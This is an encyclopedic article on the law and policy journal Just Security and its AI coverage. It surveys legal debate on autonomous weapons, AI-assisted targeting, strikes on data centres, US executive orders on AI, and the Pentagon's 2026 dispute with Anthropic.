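# Just Security and its coverage of AI governance

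## What Just Security is and how it came to cover AI

Just Security is a daily online journal of law and policy based at New York University School of Law. It began in September 2013 as a blog on US national-security law and now also covers human rights, democracy and technology. Most of its authors are outside contributors, including law professors, former government lawyers, advocates from civil-society groups and, occasionally, people affected by the policies under discussion. The editors want articles to be useful to officials, legislators, lawyers, journalists, academics and the general public, and they aim to keep everything free to read. Artificial intelligence was a minor subject for the journal until 2023, but the editors' catalogue of AI articles lists 76 from 2026, up to 2 November.

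### Editors and home

The first editors-in-chief were Ryan Goodman, a law professor at NYU, and Steve Vladeck, then a law professor at American University. Goodman said in NYU Law's *New blog Just Security to launch, led by Ryan Goodman* that they wanted legal experts to give decision-makers "rapid reactions" to hard security problems. They recruited a board of four executive editors and seventeen founding editors (Stanford CIS, 2013). Its members included Harold Hongju Koh, the State Department's top lawyer in Barack Obama's first term, and Jameel Jaffer, who had litigated against the government over targeted killing and wiretapping for the American Civil Liberties Union.

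The journal was first based at NYU's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. It has been at the law school's Reiss Center on Law and Security since 2018, according to Orey's *Broadening the Conversation*, a profile that NYU Law published in 2022. In 2020 Vladeck handed over to Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, and announced in Just Security that he would stay on as an executive editor. Goodman and Bridgeman still run the journal together in late 2026, and Just Security's *Community Spotlight* lists both as co-editors-in-chief. Many older descriptions are out of date. ABA Journal's *Just Security*, an entry in the American Bar Association's magazine, still lists Vladeck as in charge and places the journal at its original home.

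### How an article reaches the site

Just Security accepts submissions from anyone. In its guide for authors, it asks them to email a full draft, not a pitch, and to promise that no other outlet has it. The editors try to answer within five business days, though some submissions get no reply. Most articles run from 1,200 to 2,500 words, put the conclusion in the opening paragraph and use links instead of footnotes. Authors must tell the reader if they took part in a case they discuss or if their organisation produced a report they discuss. The guide mentions editing and source-checking but not outside referees, so an article in the journal is closer to expert commentary than to a peer-reviewed paper.

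The guide also has a rule on authors' use of AI, which the editors updated in September 2026. Authors may use AI tools for research or for handling large data sets if they verify the results and disclose any significant use. They may not have AI write the text, even if they disclose it. In the editors' experience, the clearest sign of AI writing is a draft that looks coherent at first but proves incoherent when edited.

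Junior people do much of the editing. Orey counted 21 student editors from NYU and Yale in 2022, and the current masthead still lists student staff editors. Recent law graduates also work at Just Security as fellows. A notice for the 2025–26 posts offered fellows the chance to specialise in a subject, with AI among the suggestions, and to solicit, edit and write articles on it.

The journal calls itself editorially independent and non-partisan, and it attributes every view to the author alone, writing in a personal capacity. This matters when citing it on AI, because its contributors disagree. In August 2026 Mark MacCarthy argued for regulating Chinese AI models instead of banning them, and two weeks later Daniel Remler set out a policy of testing, standardising and restricting them.

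Just Security's independence from its host is harder to judge from outside. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's page, *Just Security*, also calls the journal editorially independent, but Goodman both co-directs the centre and edits the journal. Just Security acknowledges funding from the law school, another NYU institute, Atlantic Philanthropies, the Open Society Foundations (which the financier George Soros founded), Craig Newmark Philanthropies and individual donors, but gives no amounts. No AI company is among the named funders. Readers can also pay for a subscription on the newsletter platform Substack, though *What to Expect from Just Security*, by Goodman and Bridgeman, describes this as support for free access and not as a paywall.

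Analysis in prose is the main format, but AI turns up in nearly all the others:

- An expert backgrounder prepares readers for an event. Jessica Thibodeau wrote one in August 2026 for a UN meeting on autonomous weapons.
- "Questions for Congress" articles draft what legislators might ask officials. Oona Hathaway and two co-authors did this in November 2026 for the Defense Department's use of AI in targeting.
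- Trackers follow many cases at once, the best known being a list of lawsuits against the Trump administration's actions.
- Collections and series group articles on one subject. Just Security's *Accountable Artificial Intelligence Series* (2026) asks what ought to happen once an AI system has done real harm.
- Just Security's *Just the Docs* is a directory of primary documents.
- Syllabus supplements pick out articles for law teachers to set beside a casebook. The one on AI and emerging technology dates from August 2026.

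There is also a weekday news roundup, the Early Edition, and a podcast.

### From drones to AI

When the journal launched, the main debate was over the United States' use of drones to kill suspected terrorists, and the editors gave the subject a great deal of space. In an October 2013 article, Koh praised Obama for clarifying the standards for strikes but also asked for more openness and an end to the "Forever War". Human rights lawyers questioned whether the strikes were legal at all. Abdullahi Sheikh Abukar, who then ran the Somali Human Rights Association, wrote about Somalis who wanted someone to answer for the harm. The debate raised questions about who counts as a lawful target, how much the government may keep secret and what it owes to the people it hits by mistake. These questions returned, little changed, when armies began to use AI to choose targets. Just Security's launch post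 included a joke that a "human in the loop" was running its social media accounts, a phrase weapons lawyers use for a person who has to approve what a machine does.

Some of the first contributors also came to write about AI. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, wrote about cyber war on launch day and, in October 2026, about whether a data centre is a lawful target. Koh co-wrote two AI articles in 2026, one on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

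The earliest article in the AI archive, by Steven Feldstein and David Wong, appeared in August 2020 and covers surveillance in the United States. Twelve more followed in 2021, five of them in a single series by Corin Stone on how US intelligence agencies buy, fund and oversee AI. The journal had no one working specifically on AI, but that began to change in 2021, when Brianna Rosen joined as a senior fellow. Just Security introduced her as a former civil servant who had worked on national security for ten years, partly in Obama's White House, and had since been at Oxford's institute for the ethics and law of armed conflict. Like the journal, she came to AI from national security, writing about AI and the future of drone warfare in October 2023 and about AI and civilian deaths in Gaza that December.

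Between those two articles she opened a symposium on AI governance, subtitled "Power, Justice, and the Limits of the Law". It began on 18 October 2023, twelve days before President Biden signed his main executive order on AI. Simon Chesterman's article "The Tragedy of AI Governance" appeared the same day. After the symposium, the journal treated AI as a subject of its own and not only as part of its coverage of drones, borders or spying.

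In January 2025 Just Security announced the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies (AIET) Initiative, with Rosen as its first director. The journal planned to bring technologists and policymakers together, starting with a series of talks run with Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative* page lists 19 pieces, including podcasts, a talk by Singapore's head of cybersecurity and an article from a series on quantum computing.

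Rosen has since left that post. IAPS's *Brianna Rosen* lists her as research director for frontier security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and as a former AIET director. Just Security's *Brianna Rosen* page now lists her as an executive editor. Nobody appears to have succeeded her as AIET director. Just Security's *Masthead* lists a director of democracy initiatives but no director for AI. The only staff post with AI in its title is Junior Emerging Tech and AI Fellow, which Clara Apt holds, according to Just Security's *Clara Apt* page. The editors-in-chief are therefore presumably responsible for the AI coverage, which has grown fastest while it has had no named head.

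### How much coverage there is

Just Security's AI archive held 187 titles on 2 November 2026. The editors sort them into six groups, which are roughly as follows, with two mistyped years corrected.

| Theme | 2020–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, regulation and global competition | 5 | 9 | 15 | 24 | 22 | 75 |
| National security, war and intelligence | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 31 | 58 |
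| Democracy, elections and government use of AI | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| Surveillance and borders | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Online content and children | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Other, including liability | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| **All** | **18** | **23** | **32** | **38** | **76** | **187** |

The total for 2026 is already twice that for 2025. Nearly all of the growth is in national security, which had been flat at six or seven articles a year, and in the miscellaneous group, where several authors discussed who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Governance, the largest theme, did not grow. The boundaries between groups are loose. Articles on export controls are in both of the first two groups, and the backgrounder on autonomous weapons is under governance.

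Other pages on the site give very different totals. The tag page, Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, had 397 articles in November 2026, and the category page of the same name had 206 in late September. Some of the gap comes from the difference in date, but most of it must come from how editors use the two labels. They put the tag on anything that touches AI, including a collection on the midterm elections and an article on online campaigning for Brazil's President Lula, and use the category for articles with a closer connection. The parent category, *AI & Emerging Technology*, had 1,278 articles because it also covers cyber operations, quantum computing and much else. The archive is the best of these measures of what the journal has published on AI, but it is missing some articles, such as one in the parent category on the court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The true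 figure is probably somewhat over 200.

### Influence and outlook

Most accounts of the journal's influence come from people connected with it. In Orey's profile, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin says that ambassadors read the journal and that it influences their countries, Hathaway reports calls from policymakers, and Jaffer credits it with changing the debate on counterterrorism and war. All three were executive editors, and Orey was NYU Law's director of public affairs. Anne-Marie Slaughter, head of the think tank New America, was less closely connected to the journal and called its reputation "sterling". Goodman made the most concrete claim in the profile when he told Orey that members of Congress had drawn on the journal in questioning officials. Transcripts could confirm this, but the profile does not identify any particular question.

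Outside evidence of the journal's influence is stronger for the press than for government. Adam Liptak, the chief legal correspondent of the New York Times, featured a Just Security essay by Michael Dreeben in an article, and the New Yorker has interviewed both Bridgeman and Hathaway, but none of this coverage concerned AI. On AI, there is evidence of access to policymakers, since Rosen advised the US and British governments and took part in expert meetings for the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. It is unclear whether any government changed an AI policy because of an article in the journal.

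Just Security has drawn criticism for its outlook since it launched. On the international law blog Opinio Juris, *Welcome to the Blogosphere, Just Security!* (2013) praised the contributors but described the new site as the "progressive counterpart" to Lawfare, an older blog it considered very conservative. A reader objected that Lawfare was centrist by Washington's standards. The post also complained that the site had no comments section, so readers could not argue back in public. The journal took letters to the editor instead, and much later Goodman promised to take readers' questions in the Substack newsletter.

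The political label is partly justified. Goodman and Bridgeman both served in the Obama administration, and the journal's best-known tracker follows lawsuits against the Trump administration. They reply that they are concerned with power, whoever holds it. Goodman told Orey that the erosion of norms neither began nor ended with Trump, and after the 2020 election the editors promised to watch for overreach under Biden too. The journal's AI coverage partly supports this. While Biden was in office, Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey attacked national-security exemptions from AI rules in December 2023, and Patel and Spencer Reynolds criticised the Department of Homeland Security's record in May 2024. Still, more of the journal's articles are likely to favour legal limits on the executive than to oppose them.

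The natural comparison is with Lawfare, which Benjamin Wittes, Robert Chesney and Jack Goldsmith started in 2010 as a place for their own technical writing, as Wittes recalled in The New Republic's *Welcome to Security States*. The two sites were friendly from the start. Wittes (2013), in *Lawfare Podcast Episode #42*, welcomed Just Security as the first other site devoted wholly to national-security law with a team of prominent writers, and Vladeck (2013), in *Lawfare and Just Security*, said he planned to keep writing for both. They now organise their AI coverage differently. Lawfare has a research programme with its own director and coordinator, and McBrien (2026), in *Program Assistant, Artificial Intelligence*, advertised for another full-time employee to help cover six fields, from economics to catastrophic risk. Just Security relies much more on submitted articles, which gives it a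 wide range of authors but less control over which questions go unexamined.

Most of the argument in those articles rests on three bodies of law. International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, including who and what a military may attack. The law of US executive power determines what the president and federal agencies may do on their own authority, which must come from the Constitution or a statute. Export control law requires a company to get a government licence before certain goods, software or technology reach a foreign country or person.

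## Military AI and autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with AI in war, so the journal's contributors mostly argue from much older rules. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality requires them to give up an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions, such as checking that the target is military and choosing a weapon that will do less damage nearby.

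Under the principle of distinction, a building or other object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian. States wrote these rules into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined that treaty, but customary law binds them to largely the same rules.

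### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks to Civilians in Armed Conflict*, an early article in the AI archive, Davison and Horowitz (2021) argued that only people can apply these rules. They said the law calls for judgments about a particular attack in a particular place, and that autonomous weapons hinder those judgments. Someone who activates such a weapon does not choose a specific target, and so does not know exactly whom it will strike, or where or when. Machine learning makes this worse, because even the developers may be unable to predict or explain what the software will treat as a target. Davison and Horowitz, who both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), wanted strict limits on which autonomous weapons armies use and where. They also wanted people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off,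 and suggested ruling out any that target human beings directly.

Critics of autonomous weapons often go further and argue that the weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, so using them breaks the rule of distinction. Nathan Wood replied in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that this argument misreads the rule and defines the weapons too broadly. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find and destroy enemy radar emitters without an operator since the early 1990s. It arguably counts as autonomous, but it never has to tell soldiers from civilians. Wood's reply is strongest for weapons like the Harpy and much weaker for a drone that looks for people in a town, the case that worried Davison and Horowitz most.

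Davison and Horowitz treated the definition of autonomous weapons as fairly settled, with the United States and the ICRC both describing weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention. Noah Tan disagreed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), arguing that the term has no settled meaning and that people constantly mix up its variants. A White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 prompted Tan's article. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and ordered yearly reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and had last revised it in January 2023.

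The directive has three categories, which depend on who selects the target. The examples are Tan's.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous (roughly "human in the loop") | An operator, who picks one target or a "specific target group" | Anduril's Altius drones, as the company's chief executive described their use in 2023 |
| Operator-supervised (roughly "human on the loop") | The weapon, while an operator watches and can step in | The same Altius drones, as Anduril markets them |
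| Autonomous | The weapon, with no further human action | Russia's V2U drone, according to Ukrainian intelligence |

The Altius is in two rows because its category depends on how an army uses it. It can find, track and attack a target by itself, but its operators reportedly still make the final decision. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have been used without such human control in Libya. Its maker says that a human operator carries out its strikes, but some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that it had attacked retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The company disputes this. Inspecting the drone could not settle the dispute, because Tan is right that autonomy in this sense depends partly on orders.

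Tan worries mainly about the phrase "specific target group". The Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, which suggests that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad, but the directive sets no clear limit. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft spots a tank formation and a commander sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. Twenty minutes later the drones arrive, but the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander still selected those targets. If the swarm hits the wrong vehicles, it is also unclear whether the commander is responsible.

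Tan would fix this by revising the definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS would go further and treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan expects pressure in the same direction. AI already helps with steps before and after anyone fires, and the company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which software agents draw up courses of action for commanders. These uses don't fit easily into categories built around a single drone or missile.

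### How much human control

The directive also requires that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the setting. Many other governments prefer "meaningful human control", which Tan considers just as ambiguous.

Lena Trabucco tried to give the idea some content in *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (October 2025). She argued that control does not consist of one person pressing a button. People exercise it at three stages:

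- **Design.** Engineers choose the training data, the learning method and what the operator sees on the screen. Unrepresentative data can lead a system to misidentify targets again and again, so lawyers need to be involved from the start.
- **Command.** Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon at all, and can confine it to one area, one class of target or a limited time. They need to understand how it fails, but they do not need to write code, just as they need not know the physics of a bullet.
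- **Operation.** Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if something goes wrong.

Trabucco thinks operators, the focus of public debate, have in some ways the least control. They tend to trust the machine too much, tire during long watches and struggle to keep up with it. A poor interface can make their power to intervene little more than symbolic.

This weakens one of the safeguards that Davison and Horowitz proposed, since a person who can switch a weapon off may not notice in time that they should. It supports their other safeguards, because commanders can calmly set limits beforehand on where and against what an army uses a weapon. But spreading control over many people creates a problem that Trabucco does not resolve, and that also arises with Tan's scattered tanks. If a designer, a commander and an operator each made a reasonable decision and civilians still died, it may be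 hard to hold any of them to account.

### AI in choosing targets

Much military AI analyzes surveillance data and suggests targets to people but doesn't fire weapons itself, so it can fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon even if it heavily influences a strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. CNN reported that the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI. If Trabucco is right about operators, Hegseth's assurance is weaker than it seems, because someone who approves a machine's suggestion in a hurry may add little judgment.

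In December 2023, early in the war in Gaza, Just Security took up this subject with Rosen's article on civilian deaths there. In May 2024, Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the journal about uncertainty and bias in military AI.

Michael Loftus argues in *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026) that developers train targeting software mainly to detect threats, and that the red cross, red crescent and red crystal seem to be missing from the training data or treated as background noise. These emblems mark people and objects protected under the Geneva Conventions, and deliberately attacking someone who bears one is a war crime. Such software can also mistake aid workers for soldiers, because aid workers travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups to arrange safe passage. The Pentagon does not specifically require tests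 of whether its algorithms recognise the emblems, which Loftus considers a breach of the duty to take feasible precautions.

He proposes pass/fail tests that an algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem is present. Regional commanders would also have to confirm that a system can handle local aid groups and civilian conditions before they use it. He wants the ICRC to set up a working group on training data and standards.

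The legal argument is plausible, because testing for a few well-known symbols is cheap and looks feasible. There is weaker evidence that anyone has died because these tests were not done. Loftus points to a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 and an Israeli missile strike in Lebanon in 2023, both of which hit civilian cars loaded with water jugs. He suspects that software trained on old car-bomb patterns may have flagged the cars, but he concedes that it is impossible to know how the attackers selected them. Emblem tests would not obviously have helped in either case, since he mentions no markings on the cars. The aid convoy that Israel hit in Gaza in April 2024 did have visible markings, but they were those of the charity World Central Kitchen. Loftus accepts that algorithms would have to learn many such logos too, which is much harder than recognising three emblems.

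The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is the most frequently cited case, though AI's part in it remains unproven. A US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and killed at least 165 girls, according to *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, published on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The New York Times reported that internal US inquiries blamed outdated data for the school being wrongly listed as a military base, and called this human error, not a fault of the technology. *Lessons Learned* doubts that the two can be separated so neatly, because targeting software affects which data people see and how they use it. The objection is fair but does not show that software caused this error. Loftus also wrote that AI's contribution was not yet clear.

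*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the strike violated international humanitarian law. The strike's legality does not depend on whether the outdated entry reached the planners through an AI system or a spreadsheet, because the duty to verify a target applies in either case.

The Pentagon does not have to disclose what part AI played in civilian harm, so outsiders cannot easily find out. Loftus wants Congress to require disclosure of whether targeting algorithms contributed to such harm, which ones did, and when, even if they were used only for advice. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, pursue the same goal through hearings, and also want legislators to ask what protects civilians. Congress can arrange hearings faster than it can pass a statute, but officials can decline to answer in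 public.

In a July letter to Hegseth, Crow and Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, said the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department no longer had the staff and capabilities to meet its legal duties on civilian harm. Better algorithms would not make up for a shortage of people to investigate mistakes.

In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, by Sarah Wilbanks and John Ramming Chappell, reviewed the Senate's proposals on military AI. The two chambers' drafts of the 2027 defence bill differed somewhat. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee backed a framework based on human judgment and responsibility, but also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee wanted the Pentagon to extend Directive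 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The House version comes closer to solving the problem that Tan and CSIS describe, because it would cover software that proposes targets but does not fire weapons.

### Data centres as targets

The computers that run military AI can become targets. On 1 March 2026, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Banking and food-delivery apps stopped working, and the Emirati sites were still not running normally eleven days later. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt analysed the legality of the attacks step by step in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*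 (March 2026).

Klonowska and Schmitt start with the requirement of effective contribution. Amazon's contract to supply cloud services to the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target. The particular data centre must serve the military now or be going to serve it in the future. One that stores intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI easily meets the requirement, while one that holds personnel records for park rangers does not. Klonowska and Schmitt consider this threshold fairly low, though authorities differ on how close the link to the fighting must be. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war does not require a direct contribution, whereas a study group of the International Law Association wanted a "proximate nexus" to the fighting.

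The attack must also bring a definite advantage. Disabling the centre would do so if US forces were relying on it for operations in the region. It would not be enough that a military model had been trained there in the past, because destroying the building would no longer hinder anyone. Backup copies elsewhere reduce the advantage but do not remove it.

On the public evidence, it is doubtful that Iran's attacks met either part of the test. No public report shows that any military used these data centres. The United States generally requires contractors to keep its data on US soil or on its own bases, so military storage in the Gulf seems unlikely. Running military AI there is more plausible, because data takes less time to travel from a nearby centre. Iranian state television claimed that the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. That would not be a lawful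 reason to strike, because an attacker must establish that role first. *Bombing Clouds* (2026), by the technology and peace foundation ICT4Peace, also stresses this duty to verify. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore conclude that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the centres or almost certain to do so, but they leave open what Iran knew.

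If one of the ten server halls in such a building were running targeting software for US forces, lawyers would disagree about how to count the other nine. The United States and Israel treat the whole of an indivisible building as a military objective, so damage to the civilian servers inside would be left out of the proportionality calculation. The ICRC holds that an attacker who can identify the nine civilian halls must weigh the damage to them against the military advantage and consider less destructive methods, such as a cyber operation or a strike on the military hall alone. If the software could move to another data centre within minutes, the advantage would be small and the strike might well be disproportionate. Under both views, harm to people in and around the building counts, as does indirect harm that leads to death, injury or physical damage. The loss of vital systems at a hospital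 could therefore count, but a failed food order would not.

Klonowska and Schmitt say there is "no question" that the building and its networked servers become a military objective once part of the data centre meets the test. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, rejects that starting point and treats the building, the servers and the data as distinct objects that lawyers must assess separately. This would protect civilians better in principle, but the difference shrinks when the weapon is an explosive drone, because fire spreads from hall to hall. Klonowska and Schmitt leave aside whether civilian data is itself an "object", which would affect how much harm the attacker has to count.

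A missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March, and Iran reportedly struck another Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, according to an article from Georgia Tech. By October, Russia and Ukraine were attacking data centres too (Hall, 2026, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*). *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examined four legal questions raised by the two countries' justifications. Schmitt had considered a similar justification in July, in a Just Security article about Ukrainian strikes on Russian warehouses. President Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied parts for drones, and Schmitt wrote that if this was true, they were lawful targets despite their civilian use. Such claims are hard for outsiders to check, and harder still for data centres, because photographs don't show whose software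 is running inside.

Defending states also have a duty to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in wartime. A government that rents space for military AI in a commercial building endangers other tenants' bank records, at least on the US and Israeli view. The ICRC asks technology companies to consider how armed forces might use their products, since a company's property can lose its protection through such use. Moving military work to separate sites would help both attackers and defenders meet their duties, but it would cost more and lose some of the cloud's convenience.

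### Summits and UN talks

Governments discuss these problems in two main settings. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, cover every military use of AI and produce non-binding commitments. The UN talks in Geneva cover only lethal autonomous weapons, and many governments want them to lead to a treaty. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury have covered the summits for Just Security since 2024. In July 2026, after further UN discussions added a new forum on military AI, they described multilateral efforts as "at a crossroad". Because the new forum covers more than weapons, it could take up targeting software, which the Geneva talks largely leave out, but it also gives governments another place to talk without committing themselves.

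In her Just Security article "Artificial Urgency", Zena Assaad criticised the hype about AI at the third REAIM summit, held in February 2026. Tan makes the related point that defence contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. If diplomats believe these descriptions, they may write rules for weapons that do not work as advertised and neglect the ordinary software that armies already use.

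An expert commission advising REAIM recommended in September 2025 that people stay responsible for military AI from design to use, and that no AI ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike. Trabucco made a similar proposal about human responsibility a month later. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, is pessimistic about the chances of such limits. It cites the Trump administration's promise to dominate autonomous weapons and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for adopting AI faster. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) drew a similar conclusion from the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's ban on using its AI in fully autonomous weapons.

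The Geneva talks began with a mandate in 2013, and the UN's New Agenda for Peace later set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement. Others use softer language, such as NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal. Australia did not join the 42 states in their statement.

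Tan blames disagreement over definitions for much of the delay, and thinks governments need coherent national definitions before they can agree on international ones. In 2021, a US commission on AI and national security had already cited the lack of a definition as one reason to oppose a treaty, along with the difficulty of verification and the likelihood that adversaries would cheat. Davison and Horowitz replied that national policies alone could not solve the problem, and that states could agree on limits through new law, policy standards or best practices. Their approach seems more practical, since a rule against weapons that target people directly does not require agreement on every category of drone. Verification would still be a problem, because the same drone can switch between autonomous operation and close control.

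In a Just Security backgrounder of 31 August 2026, Thibodeau called that week's meeting on autonomous weapons "pivotal". The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Just Security's AI archive, which runs to 2 November, lists no article on the result.

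## US executive orders and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A president's authority must come from the Constitution or a statute. This rule attracted little attention while presidents mostly used their AI orders to ask agencies for reports and guidelines. It became central in 2026, when the Pentagon tried to cut off Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, from every other defence contractor.

### Orders under Biden and Trump

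Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 mostly gave agencies tasks and deadlines. Its main requirement for companies was that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. The order left most military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum, and the White House's draft rules for agencies also exempted national-security systems.

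Just Security published Patel and Toomey's objection to such exemptions that December. The objection is strong because security agencies run some of the systems that can hurt people most, such as watchlists, and those people rarely learn why software flagged them. Biden's memorandum followed in October 2024, with a framework that banned a few uses and required risk assessments for others, but the executive branch would still mostly oversee itself.

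Ashley Deeks, a law professor who once advised the National Security Council, calls the underlying problem a "double black box". The inner box is the AI, which even its users cannot fully understand, and the outer box is the secrecy of the agency using it. Either box alone is manageable, up to a point. A court can require a bank to account for an opaque credit model, and a congressional committee can question a spy behind closed doors. When an agency uses opaque AI in secret, outsiders cannot see the decision and the official who made it may be unable to explain it.

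Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told his advisers to write a plan for American dominance in AI. Their AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 steps, many meant to loosen regulation, speed up data centre construction and promote exports. The plan has no legal force of its own, but Trump signed three orders alongside it. One, on "woke AI", required agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. Those orders appear to remain in force.

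The plan also suggested steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Earlier that month the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on such rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. David Rubenstein has written for the journal about overriding state law, and Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat has written about another presidential order in June 2026.

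An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Congress must pass a law that does so, or an agency must issue a rule using power that Congress gave it. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or with the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between states.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The government has much more freedom as a customer. In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, nobody denies that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. The dispute is over what else the Pentagon may do to a supplier that refuses its terms.

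In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

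In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

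Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Afterwards, Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

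### Bridgeman's reading of § 3252

Tess Bridgeman's Just Security article *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* appeared on 2 March, before Anthropic had received formal notice, so she had to infer which law Hegseth was using. She settled on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which turned out to be one of the two laws he used.

Congress defined a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it, to spy on it or degrade it. The usual worry is a back door that a foreign intelligence service could exploit. Bridgeman thought it highly unlikely that Anthropic met this definition. Both sides had said their talks failed over terms of use, and Hegseth intended to keep using Claude for up to six months.

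The law also covers only national security systems. These include computer systems for intelligence, code-breaking, command of forces and weapons, but not routine ones for payroll, logistics or personnel. When the Pentagon buys such a system, the secretary may do three things:

1. Exclude a company that fails to meet certain qualification standards.
2. Exclude a company that fails to achieve an acceptable supply-chain rating when officials evaluate its bid.
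3. Tell a contractor not to use a particular company as a subcontractor.

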